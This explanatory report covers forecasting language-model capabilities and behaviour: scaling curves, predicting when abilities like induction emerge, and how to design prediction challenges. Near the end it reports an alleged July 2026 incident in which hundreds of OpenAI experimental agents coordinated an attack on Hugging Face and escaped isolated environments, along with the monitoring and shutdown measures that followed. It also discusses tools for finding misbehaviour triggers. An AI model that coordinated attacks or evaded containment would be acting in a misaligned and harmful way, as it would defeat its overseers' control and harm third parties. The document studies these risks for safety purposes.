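Companies train their models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, which can change their scores a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers used data from about 7,000 models to draw a curve that 98 per cent of the models should not exceed. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve is at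 83 per cent for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent for a set of hard maths problems.

They then fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On the maths problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, because developers had learned to get better results from the same compute.

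That 2-point test is easier than it sounds, because a curve so high that no model reached it would have 100 per cent of models below it and would pass. On another measure the researchers used, which penalises such a curve, the error was only about a fifth smaller than for a flat line that ignored compute. They also checked the newer models only at levels of compute that the older ones had covered, so the test did not include larger models.

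In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of progress that test scores don't show. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the important steps of a correct solution. The researchers ran models on solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger AI model) and recorded statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They combined ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible measures.

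They tested the new measures on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions saved at many points during training. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from the loss and 5.5 from compute. The new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage came mainly from avoiding the largest misses. The predictions were also for the same model later in its training, not for a larger model.

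In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. Their best measure ranked over 85 per cent of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. They picked that measure from the 80 after seeing the results, so the figure is probably a little high. The result is still impressive, but ranking text collections is easier than predicting what the resulting model can do.

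### Forecasting when an ability will appear

None of these methods predicts when a model will acquire an ability it still lacks, though changes inside the model might give some warning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small models, with ten training seeds at each of five sizes. Some abilities appeared abruptly when the model learned a pattern of attention, meaning which earlier tokens it uses when processing a new one, and the timing varied with the seed. If a simpler internal pattern forms first, it might be an early sign of the ability.

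Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* using induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "blue seven" and "blue" appears again, a model with induction predicts "seven". Earlier research had shown that before models develop induction, they develop a previous-token head, a component that links each token to the one before it.

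Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and models that formed it sooner also acquired induction sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

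A useful alarm must also stay off when the ability won't appear, so Howe trained models that could never acquire induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

Howe then stopped adjusting the rule, which predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. In a blind test on ten wider models with less repetition in their training text, all ten acquired induction within the predicted interval. In another blind test, which used a new artificial language, nine of ten models did.

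Howe then tried to break the rule by designing a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. The previous-token head now formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so the alarm was false for all ten. A stricter alarm, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in these runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that did acquire induction.

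The fixed delay also failed, because halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after about 84 per cent of the training steps needed for the ability to appear, so Howe replaced the delay with a proportion. He now predicted that induction would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, it appeared within that range in all five models.

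The new rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window of nearly 1,400 steps, while the point at which the ability emerged in the original 30 models varied by only 1,750 steps. Someone who already had 30 earlier runs with the same settings would gain little from the rule. It is more useful when the settings change, because the time the ability took to emerge varied threefold across the 80 runs.

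The blind tests and the 33 runs that could never acquire the ability make this much stronger evidence than a correlation found afterwards. Howe registered the rules in his own public code repository before the runs, so no outside body held them. The work covers only one ability in small models, and researchers already knew its precursor. As Howe says, most of the capabilities that worry people have no known precursor. In related experiments, he tried an indicator that needed no labelled examples of what the model was learning. It seemed to give very early warnings but failed its confirmation test because it gave false alarms in models that never made the jump in ability.

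### What large groups have predicted

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues ran in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes. One asked models to complete a famous saying with a different ending, and the larger models were more likely to use the original ending.

Many of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim, Tay and Le tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved.

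Entrants won the contest by finding a decline that already existed, so it didn't test forecasting. But the reversals show that extrapolation is risky, because anyone who had extended the contest's curves by a factor of five would have been wrong about most of the tasks. Chance in training may also cause some of these patterns. In one artificial task that Zhao and colleagues studied, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

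Other projects have asked many people for forecasts. Around the end of 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus started a tournament on AI progress that included questions about future benchmark records. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed people on how far AI would progress during 2025. Respondents forecast a best score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and the actual best was 80.9 per cent. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

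The RE-Bench forecast was very close. The SWE-bench forecast was off by only 7 points, but the best system failed on 19 per cent of the problems, over half as many again as the 12 per cent the forecast implied. The errors were in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that the group was generally too optimistic or too cautious. Judging its skill would also require comparing its forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the previous year's trend.

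Forecasts like these concern the best result that any company publishes by a certain date. That result depends on how much companies spend, when they release their models and whether they run the benchmark at all. A group could therefore be good at predicting benchmark records without being able to predict what a particular training run will produce.

### Too few independent cases

A many-team challenge on future capabilities would need many holdout models, which don't exist at the largest sizes. Howe notes that a leading company has only one run of its biggest model. Researchers can train small models repeatedly with different random seeds, but the largest Pythia models with ten seeds have 410 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues estimate that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

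Giving each new model hundreds of tests helps less than one might expect. If a model turns out stronger than a team expected, the team will probably underestimate it on most of the tests at once. When n errors of equal variance all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 100 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent cases per model is about 2. Five new models with 100 tests each would give 500 scores but only about 10 independent cases. Ye and colleagues' data have the same weakness, because their 56,143 results came from just six model families.

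With so few cases, having many teams makes the best score misleading. If 100 teams tossed coins to predict whether each of five new models would have a certain ability, the chance that at least one team got all five right would be 96 per cent. The organisers would probably report a perfect score even though no team had any skill at predicting the ability.

Waiting for more models doesn't solve the problem, because developers keep changing how they train them. Models from 2023 and 2026 differ in data, design and post-training as well as size, so they don't come from the same population. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, for example, newer models kept scoring above the maths curve.

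## How should a challenge on AI behaviour be designed?

Many weaknesses of earlier contests came from decisions the organisers made before any team joined. Organisers of a challenge on AI behaviour face the same decisions, several of which can make a subject model look more or less predictable than it is.

### Runs or rates

The Fragile Families Challenge organisers chose six outcomes from about 1,500 that the study had measured when the children were 15. They looked for outcomes that were important, poorly understood and well measured, and they wanted the yes-or-no outcomes to be reasonably common. Serious AI misbehaviour meets the first three conditions, but it is rare.

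The organiser then has to decide whether to score predictions of single runs or of the rate at which a behaviour occurs across a prompt's runs. The choice doesn't affect the teams' ranking, because the variation between a prompt's runs adds the same amount to every team's average squared error. But chance lowers R² much more for single runs than for rates, so the organiser should publish both R² figures along with the noise floor. This takes almost no extra work once the model has answered each prompt several times.

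### Errors by the judge

Somebody has to decide whether each reply counts as misbehaviour. For hundreds of thousands of replies, that is usually another language model, known as an AI judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect of its mistakes. They wrote it for correct answers, but it works equally well for misbehaviour. If the judge catches a share s of real misbehaviour and passes a share t of harmless replies, then on average:

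judged rate = (s + t − 1) × true rate + (1 − t)

With s = 0.9 and t = 0.95, the measured difference in rate between any two prompts is 85 per cent of the true difference, and false alarms add 5 points to every rate. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the true rates were 2 and 50 per cent, and a perfect predictor could explain 33 per cent of the variance in single outcomes. With this judge, the measured rates would be 6.7 and 47.5 per cent, and a perfect predictor could explain only 16 per cent of the variance, although the subject model had not changed.

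Rearranging the formula corrects the average. The judge would report 10.8 per cent overall, and (0.108 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 recovers the true 6.8 per cent. This doesn't correct the individual labels, so their errors still affect the teams' scores. It also requires people to label enough replies to measure s and t. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Even with unlimited test data, about 200 human labels are needed there to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

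False alarms do much more damage when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, over 90 per cent of those it flags are harmless. People would have to check every flagged reply before the organiser used it as an outcome.

A judge's random mistakes make a model's behaviour look less predictable, but consistent mistakes can make it look more predictable. If a judge flags every reply that mentions poison, including ordinary pharmacy advice, a team can learn to predict the flags without learning anything about misbehaviour. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a consistent error when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted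 wrong answers that it would have given too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against assuming, without a specific justification, that a judge's accuracy on one model applies to another. Organisers could check the contest for such errors by rescoring the leading teams on replies that people have labelled.

Automatic scoring can rank entrants correctly but misjudge the gaps between them. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) ran a contest in which AI systems solved new puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Automatic scoring, which compared answers with the official solutions, put five systems in the same order as the olympiad's human jury, but it gave weak systems about 13 points too many and strong ones too few. Such errors would do little harm in a contest held to find a winner, but a challenge on AI behaviour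 is meant to measure how far the best team is from perfect.

### Splitting the data

If near-copies of a prompt appear in both the training data and the holdout data, a team can do well by looking up the nearest match. The organiser should therefore group similar prompts and keep each group within one set. To make their sets comparable, the Fragile Families organisers sorted families by city, background and outcomes, took them eight at a time, and randomly assigned four to training, one to the leaderboard and three to the holdout data. The organiser of an AI challenge could do the same with groups of prompts, sorted by kind of task and rate of misbehaviour.

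That split measures prediction for new prompts of a familiar kind. Earlier results on exam questions suggest that accuracy will fall sharply on new kinds of task, and perhaps on new models too. New prompts, new kinds of task and new models should therefore each have their own holdout data and published score. A single average over all three would depend mostly on how many cases of each the organiser included.

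The hidden cases also have to be new to any AI system that a team uses. Sánchez and colleagues used problems written for the 2026 olympiad, and members of its jury uploaded them directly, so neither the teams nor the other organisers saw them. The final ranking, however, covered all the tasks, including those on which teams had received scores during the contest. With only 14 tasks, the organisers could hold few back, but a challenge meant to measure predictability should base its final score only on cases for which teams have received no earlier scores.

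### Levels of access

An organiser can measure how much each kind of information improves predictions by having teams predict the same hidden outcomes in several rounds, giving them more information each time, and scoring every round.

| Level | What the teams gain |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | The hidden prompts, plus training prompts with their outcomes |
| Past outputs | The subject model's full replies to the training prompts |
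| Activations | The numbers inside the model after it has read each hidden prompt |
| Sibling model | Permission to run a sibling on the hidden prompts |
| Full copy | Permission to run the subject model itself, a fixed number of times |

Suppose the best R² at the five levels is 0.15, 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90. Reading old replies would have helped little, while the activations would contain much that teams could not work out from the text. The jump from 0.50 to 0.90 would suggest that much of the behaviour depends on chance differences between training runs, since a sibling has the same design and data. An auditor could use these figures to decide which kind of access to ask for.

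These differences depend on the order of the levels. Activations might add almost nothing for a team that could already run a sibling model. Teams also get better with practice, which would inflate the apparent value of whatever they receive last. The organiser could estimate the effect of practice by having some teams join at a later level.

A team can also gain access by accident. If its program consults an AI service that happens to run the subject model, the team effectively has a full copy while competing at the lowest access level. Sánchez and colleagues ran every submission without a network connection, on one modest graphics chip, with a 30-minute limit. Similar restrictions would let an organiser enforce the access levels, though limiting computing power also restricts which models teams can choose.

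### Baselines and the number of prompts

The weak baseline in the Dutch birth challenge made the teams' predictions look better than they were. To avoid this, the baselines should include at least the average rate for each kind of task, the previous model's rate, and other models' rates on the same prompts. Each baseline should use only the information available to teams at that level. The organiser should publish these baselines before the contest, along with the judge, the scoring rule and the number of runs per prompt. Otherwise the organiser could easily add runs until a favoured result appeared.

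The number of prompts depends on how small a difference between predictors the organiser wants to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fifth of runs on every prompt, predictor A always says 0.2 and predictor B always says 0.3. When the model misbehaves, A's squared error is 0.15 higher than B's (0.64 against 0.49). When it doesn't, A's is 0.05 lower (0.04 against 0.09). On average A is better by 0.01, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.08. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the organiser needs:

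number of prompts = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ average difference)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Here the organiser needs 7.85 × 8², or about 500 prompts with one run each. If B predicted 0.25 instead, the organiser would need about 2,000. The calculation assumes that the predictors are compared prompt by prompt. Comparing their average scores on separate sets of prompts would require about 6,500 prompts in each set to detect the original difference.

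The gap between two real predictors is larger on some prompts than on others, and repeating a prompt doesn't remove that variation. If G is the variance of the true gap across prompts and W is the variance due to chance in one run, the variance per prompt with k runs is G + W/k. With G = 0.0016, W = 0.0064 and a target difference of 0.005, the organiser needs about 2,500 prompts with one run each, 1,500 with two or 600 with twenty, and at least 500 however many runs each prompt gets. New prompts are therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs for comparing teams, but estimating the noise floor takes at least two runs per prompt.

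Even a large contest may not have a clear winner. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, re-examined a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. They compared the leading submission with the next nine on 8,400 hidden outcomes. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

### How a leaderboard leaks the answers

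Teams like to see their progress, but every score they see gives them a little information about the hidden outcomes. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a team's score without any skill at prediction. The team submits random yes-or-no guesses and keeps the submissions that, by luck, score above 50 per cent. For each case, it then submits the answer that most of the kept submissions gave.

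With 4,000 leaderboard outcomes and 300 submissions, the vote would score about 56 per cent on the leaderboard but only 50 per cent on new data. With 400 outcomes, it would score about 69 per cent on the leaderboard. A total of 300 submissions is realistic, since Sánchez and colleagues allowed ten a day for a month. Honest teams can inflate their leaderboard scores in a similar way without meaning to, by keeping every change that raises their score and undoing every change that lowers it.

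A separate holdout for final scoring keeps the final scores trustworthy, especially if each team may nominate only one or two submissions for it. But teams that rely on the public leaderboard to guide their work can still spend weeks improving the wrong thing.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the team's best Brier score so far is 0.200 and the margin is 0.005. A submission that scores 0.197 leaves the displayed score at 0.200, while one that scores 0.192 changes it to 0.190, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest 0.005. A team using the random-guess attack then learns almost nothing from most attempts, and each success makes the next one less likely.

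When an ordinary leaderboard is attacked, its error can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions, so it can be ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by only about a quarter over the same range. Another version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best.

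When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from the photograph contest's 200 teams, the rankings hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. The Ladder is therefore a precaution, most useful when the leaderboard has few cases. It protects less well against a person with many accounts. The amount of data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), so the organiser also has to check who is behind each team.

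The Fragile Families organisers added a way to detect teams that were fitting the leaderboard. They filled in missing outcomes on the leaderboard with values drawn at random from the other families. Nobody can predict a random draw, so a team that appeared to do so must have been fitting the leaderboard.

### Recruiting teams

The Fragile Families organisers received applications from 457 researchers and gave data to 437 of them, who often worked in groups. They gave prizes for the best score on each of the six outcomes. Princeton University (2017) also reported awards for novel approaches that used ideas from social science and data science, and a Foundational Prize for the contribution that most helped other participants.

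Gregory Gundersen, a graduate student in computer science, won the Foundational Prize. He turned the study's codebooks into a form that a program could read. In his interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik explains why this mattered. The organisers had thought their data were clean, since researchers had used them in hundreds of papers. Social scientists usually picked a few variables and prepared each by hand. Data scientists wanted to use all 13,000, and asked for a list of the variables whose codes stood for unordered categories, which no earlier user had requested.

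An organiser who wants to measure predictability has good reason to reward teams for sharing useful tools. Every team that gives up over file formats, or spends its time on them, adds to the learning error. If only the top score wins a prize, teams have a reason to keep their tools to themselves.

Salganik also told Maffeo and Rudin that the organisers often could not reproduce the results in participants' papers, even with the code and data. Asking teams to submit working programs from the start avoids some of this, but some programs may not run. In the linguistics contest, almost a fifth of the 731 submissions failed to run. A starter program and a practice environment would probably help many teams avoid this.

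Before showing the results in talks, Salganik asks audiences to raise their hands for the accuracy they expect. Machine-learning audiences often expect higher accuracy than social scientists do. The organiser of an AI challenge could collect such guesses in writing before the contest, from the teams and from the subject model's developer, so that nobody could plausibly claim afterwards to have known the answer all along.

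### AI systems as contestants

Many teams will now use AI systems to make their predictions, and some entries may involve little human work. These systems are about as good as the best people at general forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals' combined forecasts beat the bots' by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points a year earlier.

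On a yes-or-no question, the gap in points is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means the bots' probability was typically 18 per cent lower than the professionals', and a gap of 0.26 points means it was about a quarter of 1 per cent lower. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate comparison with people with exceptional forecasting records. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but the leaderboard is public.

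These contests are about elections, prices and other public events, so they are only indirect evidence of skill at predicting a model's replies. Still, they suggest that an organiser should welcome AI predictors, because a challenge that excluded them would probably underestimate how well those replies can be predicted.

The danger is that a hundred teams may rely on the same few models. In a survey after the spring Metaculus round, the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied all used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, nine of them GPT-5.4. In the linguistics contest, nine of the top ten entries ran versions of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, the largest that fitted within the organisers' computing limit. The organisers set the limit to make the contest fair, but it also made the entries similar.

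Even different models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. This rate was higher among more accurate models, even those made by different companies, so the best predictors may be the least independent.

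Voting doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots. That result is less clearly due to shared errors, because many of the bots may have been weak.

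Agreement among AI-assisted teams is poor evidence that they have reached the limit of what can be predicted, because their errors may be correlated. By the formula for correlated tests, 100 teams whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent teams. The organiser can ask teams to declare which models they used, report the correlations within and between those groups, and reserve prizes for good predictions made by other means. Entering several leading models with one plain prompt as baselines would also help. Metaculus does this with its own bots, and the comparison shows how much the outside teams add to the models they use.

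### Restricted release

A program that accurately predicts triggers can also help people find them. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, one input in 10,000 caused misbehaviour, but a team had found a group of inputs in which 8 per cent did. An attacker choosing inputs at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average for one success, compared with about 12 using the team's program. The training data are also dangerous because they include prompts that cause misbehaviour.

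The nearest precedent is how the Fragile Families organisers protected privacy. Their data described vulnerable children, and someone might have identified them. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, 2018) describes how the organisers listed possible threats, reduced them and sought outside advice. They removed genetic and geographic information, altered some variables and added random noise to others. These precautions also left less information to predict from, so they may have lowered the best achievable score.

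In a challenge about triggers, the organiser could vet the teams, run their programs on its own computers and return only scores. It could also choose behaviours that are informative but not very dangerous, such as lying about finished work, rather than giving instructions for making weapons. After the contest, it could publish the scores and a general account of the methods, but give the programs and successful prompts only to the developer and trusted safety researchers.

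A sealed contest gives outsiders fewer ways to check the result and will probably attract fewer teams. By contrast, the Fragile Families teams released their code, so anyone can look for a method they missed or try to beat them. Publishing only after the subject model has been retired would be safer, but some triggers may still work on its successors.

### An illustrative contest on triggers

The numbers in this sketch and the next are only examples. The organiser picks three models and five kinds of task, such as answering medical questions or repairing software, and defines one or two kinds of misbehaviour for each.

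| | Training prompts | Leaderboard prompts | Final holdout prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar kinds of task | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| One new kind of task | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Two of the models answer all 13,000 prompts 20 times each. The third answers only the 5,000 final prompts, also 20 times each, and teams see none of its outcomes. This makes 620,000 replies. The design allows separate scores for new prompts, a new kind of task and a new model. Each kind of task has 1,000 final prompts. The calculation above suggested about 600 prompts with 20 runs each, and the extra prompts allow for some being similar to one another.

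To collect enough examples of misbehaviour, the organiser runs a filter that takes little compute over a million ordinary prompts. Half of the contest's prompts come from the 10,000 that the filter rates riskiest, and the other half come at random from the rest. Each prompt in the second half then represents about 152 ordinary ones. If the model always misbehaved on one prompt in the second half, the estimated rate in ordinary use would rise by 1.5 in 10,000. Estimates for ordinary use would therefore be much less precise than scores on the contest's prompts, and the organiser should publish these estimates separately, using a score suited to rare events.

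An AI judge labels every reply, and people also label 500 replies for each combination of model and kind of task, or 7,500 in all. The teams' programs run offline. The contest has five rounds, one for each level of access, and teams submit their final predictions for each round before they get the next level of access. The sibling round needs a developer willing to repeat at least the last stage of training with a new seed. If no developer agrees, the organiser can still run the other four rounds with models whose parameters are public.

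### An illustrative contest on capabilities

A contest on capabilities needs many models, so most of them have to be small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues' estimates imply that the cost of a training run rises with the square of the model's size, which gives these approximate costs:

| Parameters | Models, each with its own seed | Use | Cost, relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 50 | Training data | 0.003 |
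| 17 million | 50 | Training data | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 50 | Training data | 0.05 |
| 67 million | 50 | Training data | 0.20 |
| 134 million | 30 | Holdout data | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 1 | Sealed forecast | 1.00 |

All 231 models together would cost about 1.7 times as much as the largest one alone. The organiser tests them on 20 abilities, including some that none of the 200 training models has acquired. Five of these abilities are controls like Howe's. The models can't acquire them because the training text contains nothing to learn them from, so any prediction that a model will acquire one is a false alarm.

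Teams first predict, from the training plan alone, what share of the 30 hidden models will acquire each ability. With 30 models, the measured share has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the organiser could easily judge which of two forecasts was more accurate if they were 20 and 60 per cent, but not if they were 50 and 60. Teams then see the first fifth of each hidden model's training and predict which models will acquire each ability, and when. Comparing the two sets of predictions shows how much teams can learn about the seed's effect from early training.

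A well-funded team could train its own models with 134 million parameters and measure the answer instead of predicting it. To prevent this, the organiser would have to keep part of the training text secret.

Forecasts for the largest model have to be final before its training begins. Each team deposits its file with an outside body, which publishes a short code computed from the contents. Changing the file would change the code, so nobody could revise a forecast unnoticed. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, testing 20 abilities in one model provides only about as much evidence as two independent cases. The organiser should therefore publish every forecast beside the result without naming a winner. The exercise should be repeated with each new large model until there are enough cases to compare the teams.

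## What would a low or a high ceiling mean for safety?

Drawing conclusions about safety from a contest's best score requires comparing it with both the baseline and the noise floor. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, always predicting the average rate scored 0.0634 and the noise floor was 0.0426, so no team could improve on the baseline by more than 0.0208. A team that scores 0.058 has achieved about a quarter of that improvement, and one that scores 0.044 has achieved over 90 per cent. The two scores correspond to R² values of 0.09 and 0.31, both of which most readers would call low.

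### Four patterns of results

If the best score is close to the noise floor, as 0.044 is, the teams have found nearly all the predictable patterns in the model's behaviour, and recruiting more teams would help little. The remaining error comes from the model's randomness, so only a change to the model or its settings can make single answers easier to predict. The company now knows which prompts to refuse, though the model may still be unsafe.

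When the best score is far above the noise floor, agreement among the teams can help explain the gap. Suppose every team sees the whole input and scores about 0.058, and their predictions are nearly identical. The noise floor shows that better predictions are possible in principle from the same information, so the teams must share a blind spot, perhaps because they all rely on the same few AI models. A provider should assume that its own filters share it, and the organiser could test the explanation by recruiting teams that work differently. In the Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, agreement among teams was some evidence of a limit in the data.

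If the teams score 0.058 but disagree, the contest has probably underestimated the ceiling. If two teams reached that score with well-calibrated predictions based on unrelated signals, averaging their predictions would give a score of about 0.055. Adding together each team's departures from the average rate would give about 0.053, which is half of what is attainable. The organiser should hold another round in which teams share their code before anyone calls the model unpredictable.

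Teams may also predict well on familiar inputs and badly on new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can happen even to an observer with unlimited data. In its example, a medical AI has learned that treatment A works for 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure varies, and treatment B for 40 per cent. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. On one account of how the treatments work, A would help 80 per cent of these patients and B 20 per cent, while on another, A would help 40 per cent and B 80 per cent. Both accounts fit all the earlier results perfectly, so an observer can't tell which one the AI has learned, or which treatment it will choose.

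Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out particular actions in a new setting, provided the AI picks whatever it expects to work best. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in the old data. A contest with this pattern of results would therefore support using the model on familiar tasks and requiring refusals or human review for the rest. Collecting more familiar prompts would not solve the problem on unfamiliar tasks.

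### What a low ceiling would justify

An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Suppose nobody can predict which tasks an AI agent will get wrong, but it makes a wrong payment in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about 100 wrong payments a day, and between 80 and 120 on about 95 per cent of days. If the company also stops the agent from spending more than $100 on any task, the expected loss from these errors is at most $10,000 a day.

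The rate itself is the larger uncertainty. OpenAI's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which would turn $10,000 into $15,000, and its worst for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, which would turn $10,000 into $210,000. A sensible limit on exposure has to allow for errors of that size.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. If someone publishes a prompt that tricks the agent, thousands of copies may fail on the same afternoon. Agents can also act together. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that hundreds of the company's experimental agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days in July 2026.

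A low ceiling also strengthens the case for safeguards that work without anyone predicting which inputs will cause failures, such as releasing a model in stages. If the first users send 3 million messages and none causes a particular kind of failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, the next 300 million messages could still bring 300 failures, so the company should expand access gradually and keep checking.

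Monitoring and the ability to stop a system have the same advantage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, because the July incident showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This helps only if monitoring detects the problem in time. By OpenAI's account, which the Attorney General repeats, the company learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it had lost control.

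These safeguards all still require some foresight. A monitor has to detect harm, and the designers of an isolated environment have to anticipate the ways out of it. But foreseeing a type of failure is much easier than foreseeing which prompt will cause it.

Weak predictions can still be useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which a small program predicted whether GPT-3 models would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

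### Should anyone deploy a model that nobody can predict?

Some researchers would draw a stricter conclusion from a low ceiling. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability before performance, and that using systems only in conditions where they are predictably safe is a key principle of safety. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so its owner can keep to straight roads. Another's follow no discernible pattern, so its owner can't tell which trips will be safe. A car that always crashes is also perfectly predictable, so the paper concedes that predictability alone isn't enough.

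*AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that large neural networks are not safe, because nobody can explain how their billions of connections produce what they do. It claims that the only way to predict from theory how a network will behave on a set of inputs is to run it on exactly those inputs. It adds that better engineers, or even a superintelligent AI, would not overcome this.

That may be true of predictions from theory, but statistical predictions, such as the misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues forecast, don't need one. They are enough when mistakes are limited and reversible. The argument against deployment is much stronger where a single failure would be catastrophic, because even a good estimate of the average rate can't rule out that failure.

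Another response to a low ceiling is that the prediction methods are poor and will improve. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method reveals a pattern, which is close to Yan and Rahal's objection to the word "irreducible". In OpenAI's work, for example, Williams and colleagues blamed their simulation for many of their largest errors, and they also tried to make it more realistic for a particularly hard case, a model writing software with tools.

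Letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm that the researchers wanted to predict, so they had another model invent the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell real work from simulated work. At first, it mistook simulated work for real work 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the third model couldn't tell the difference.

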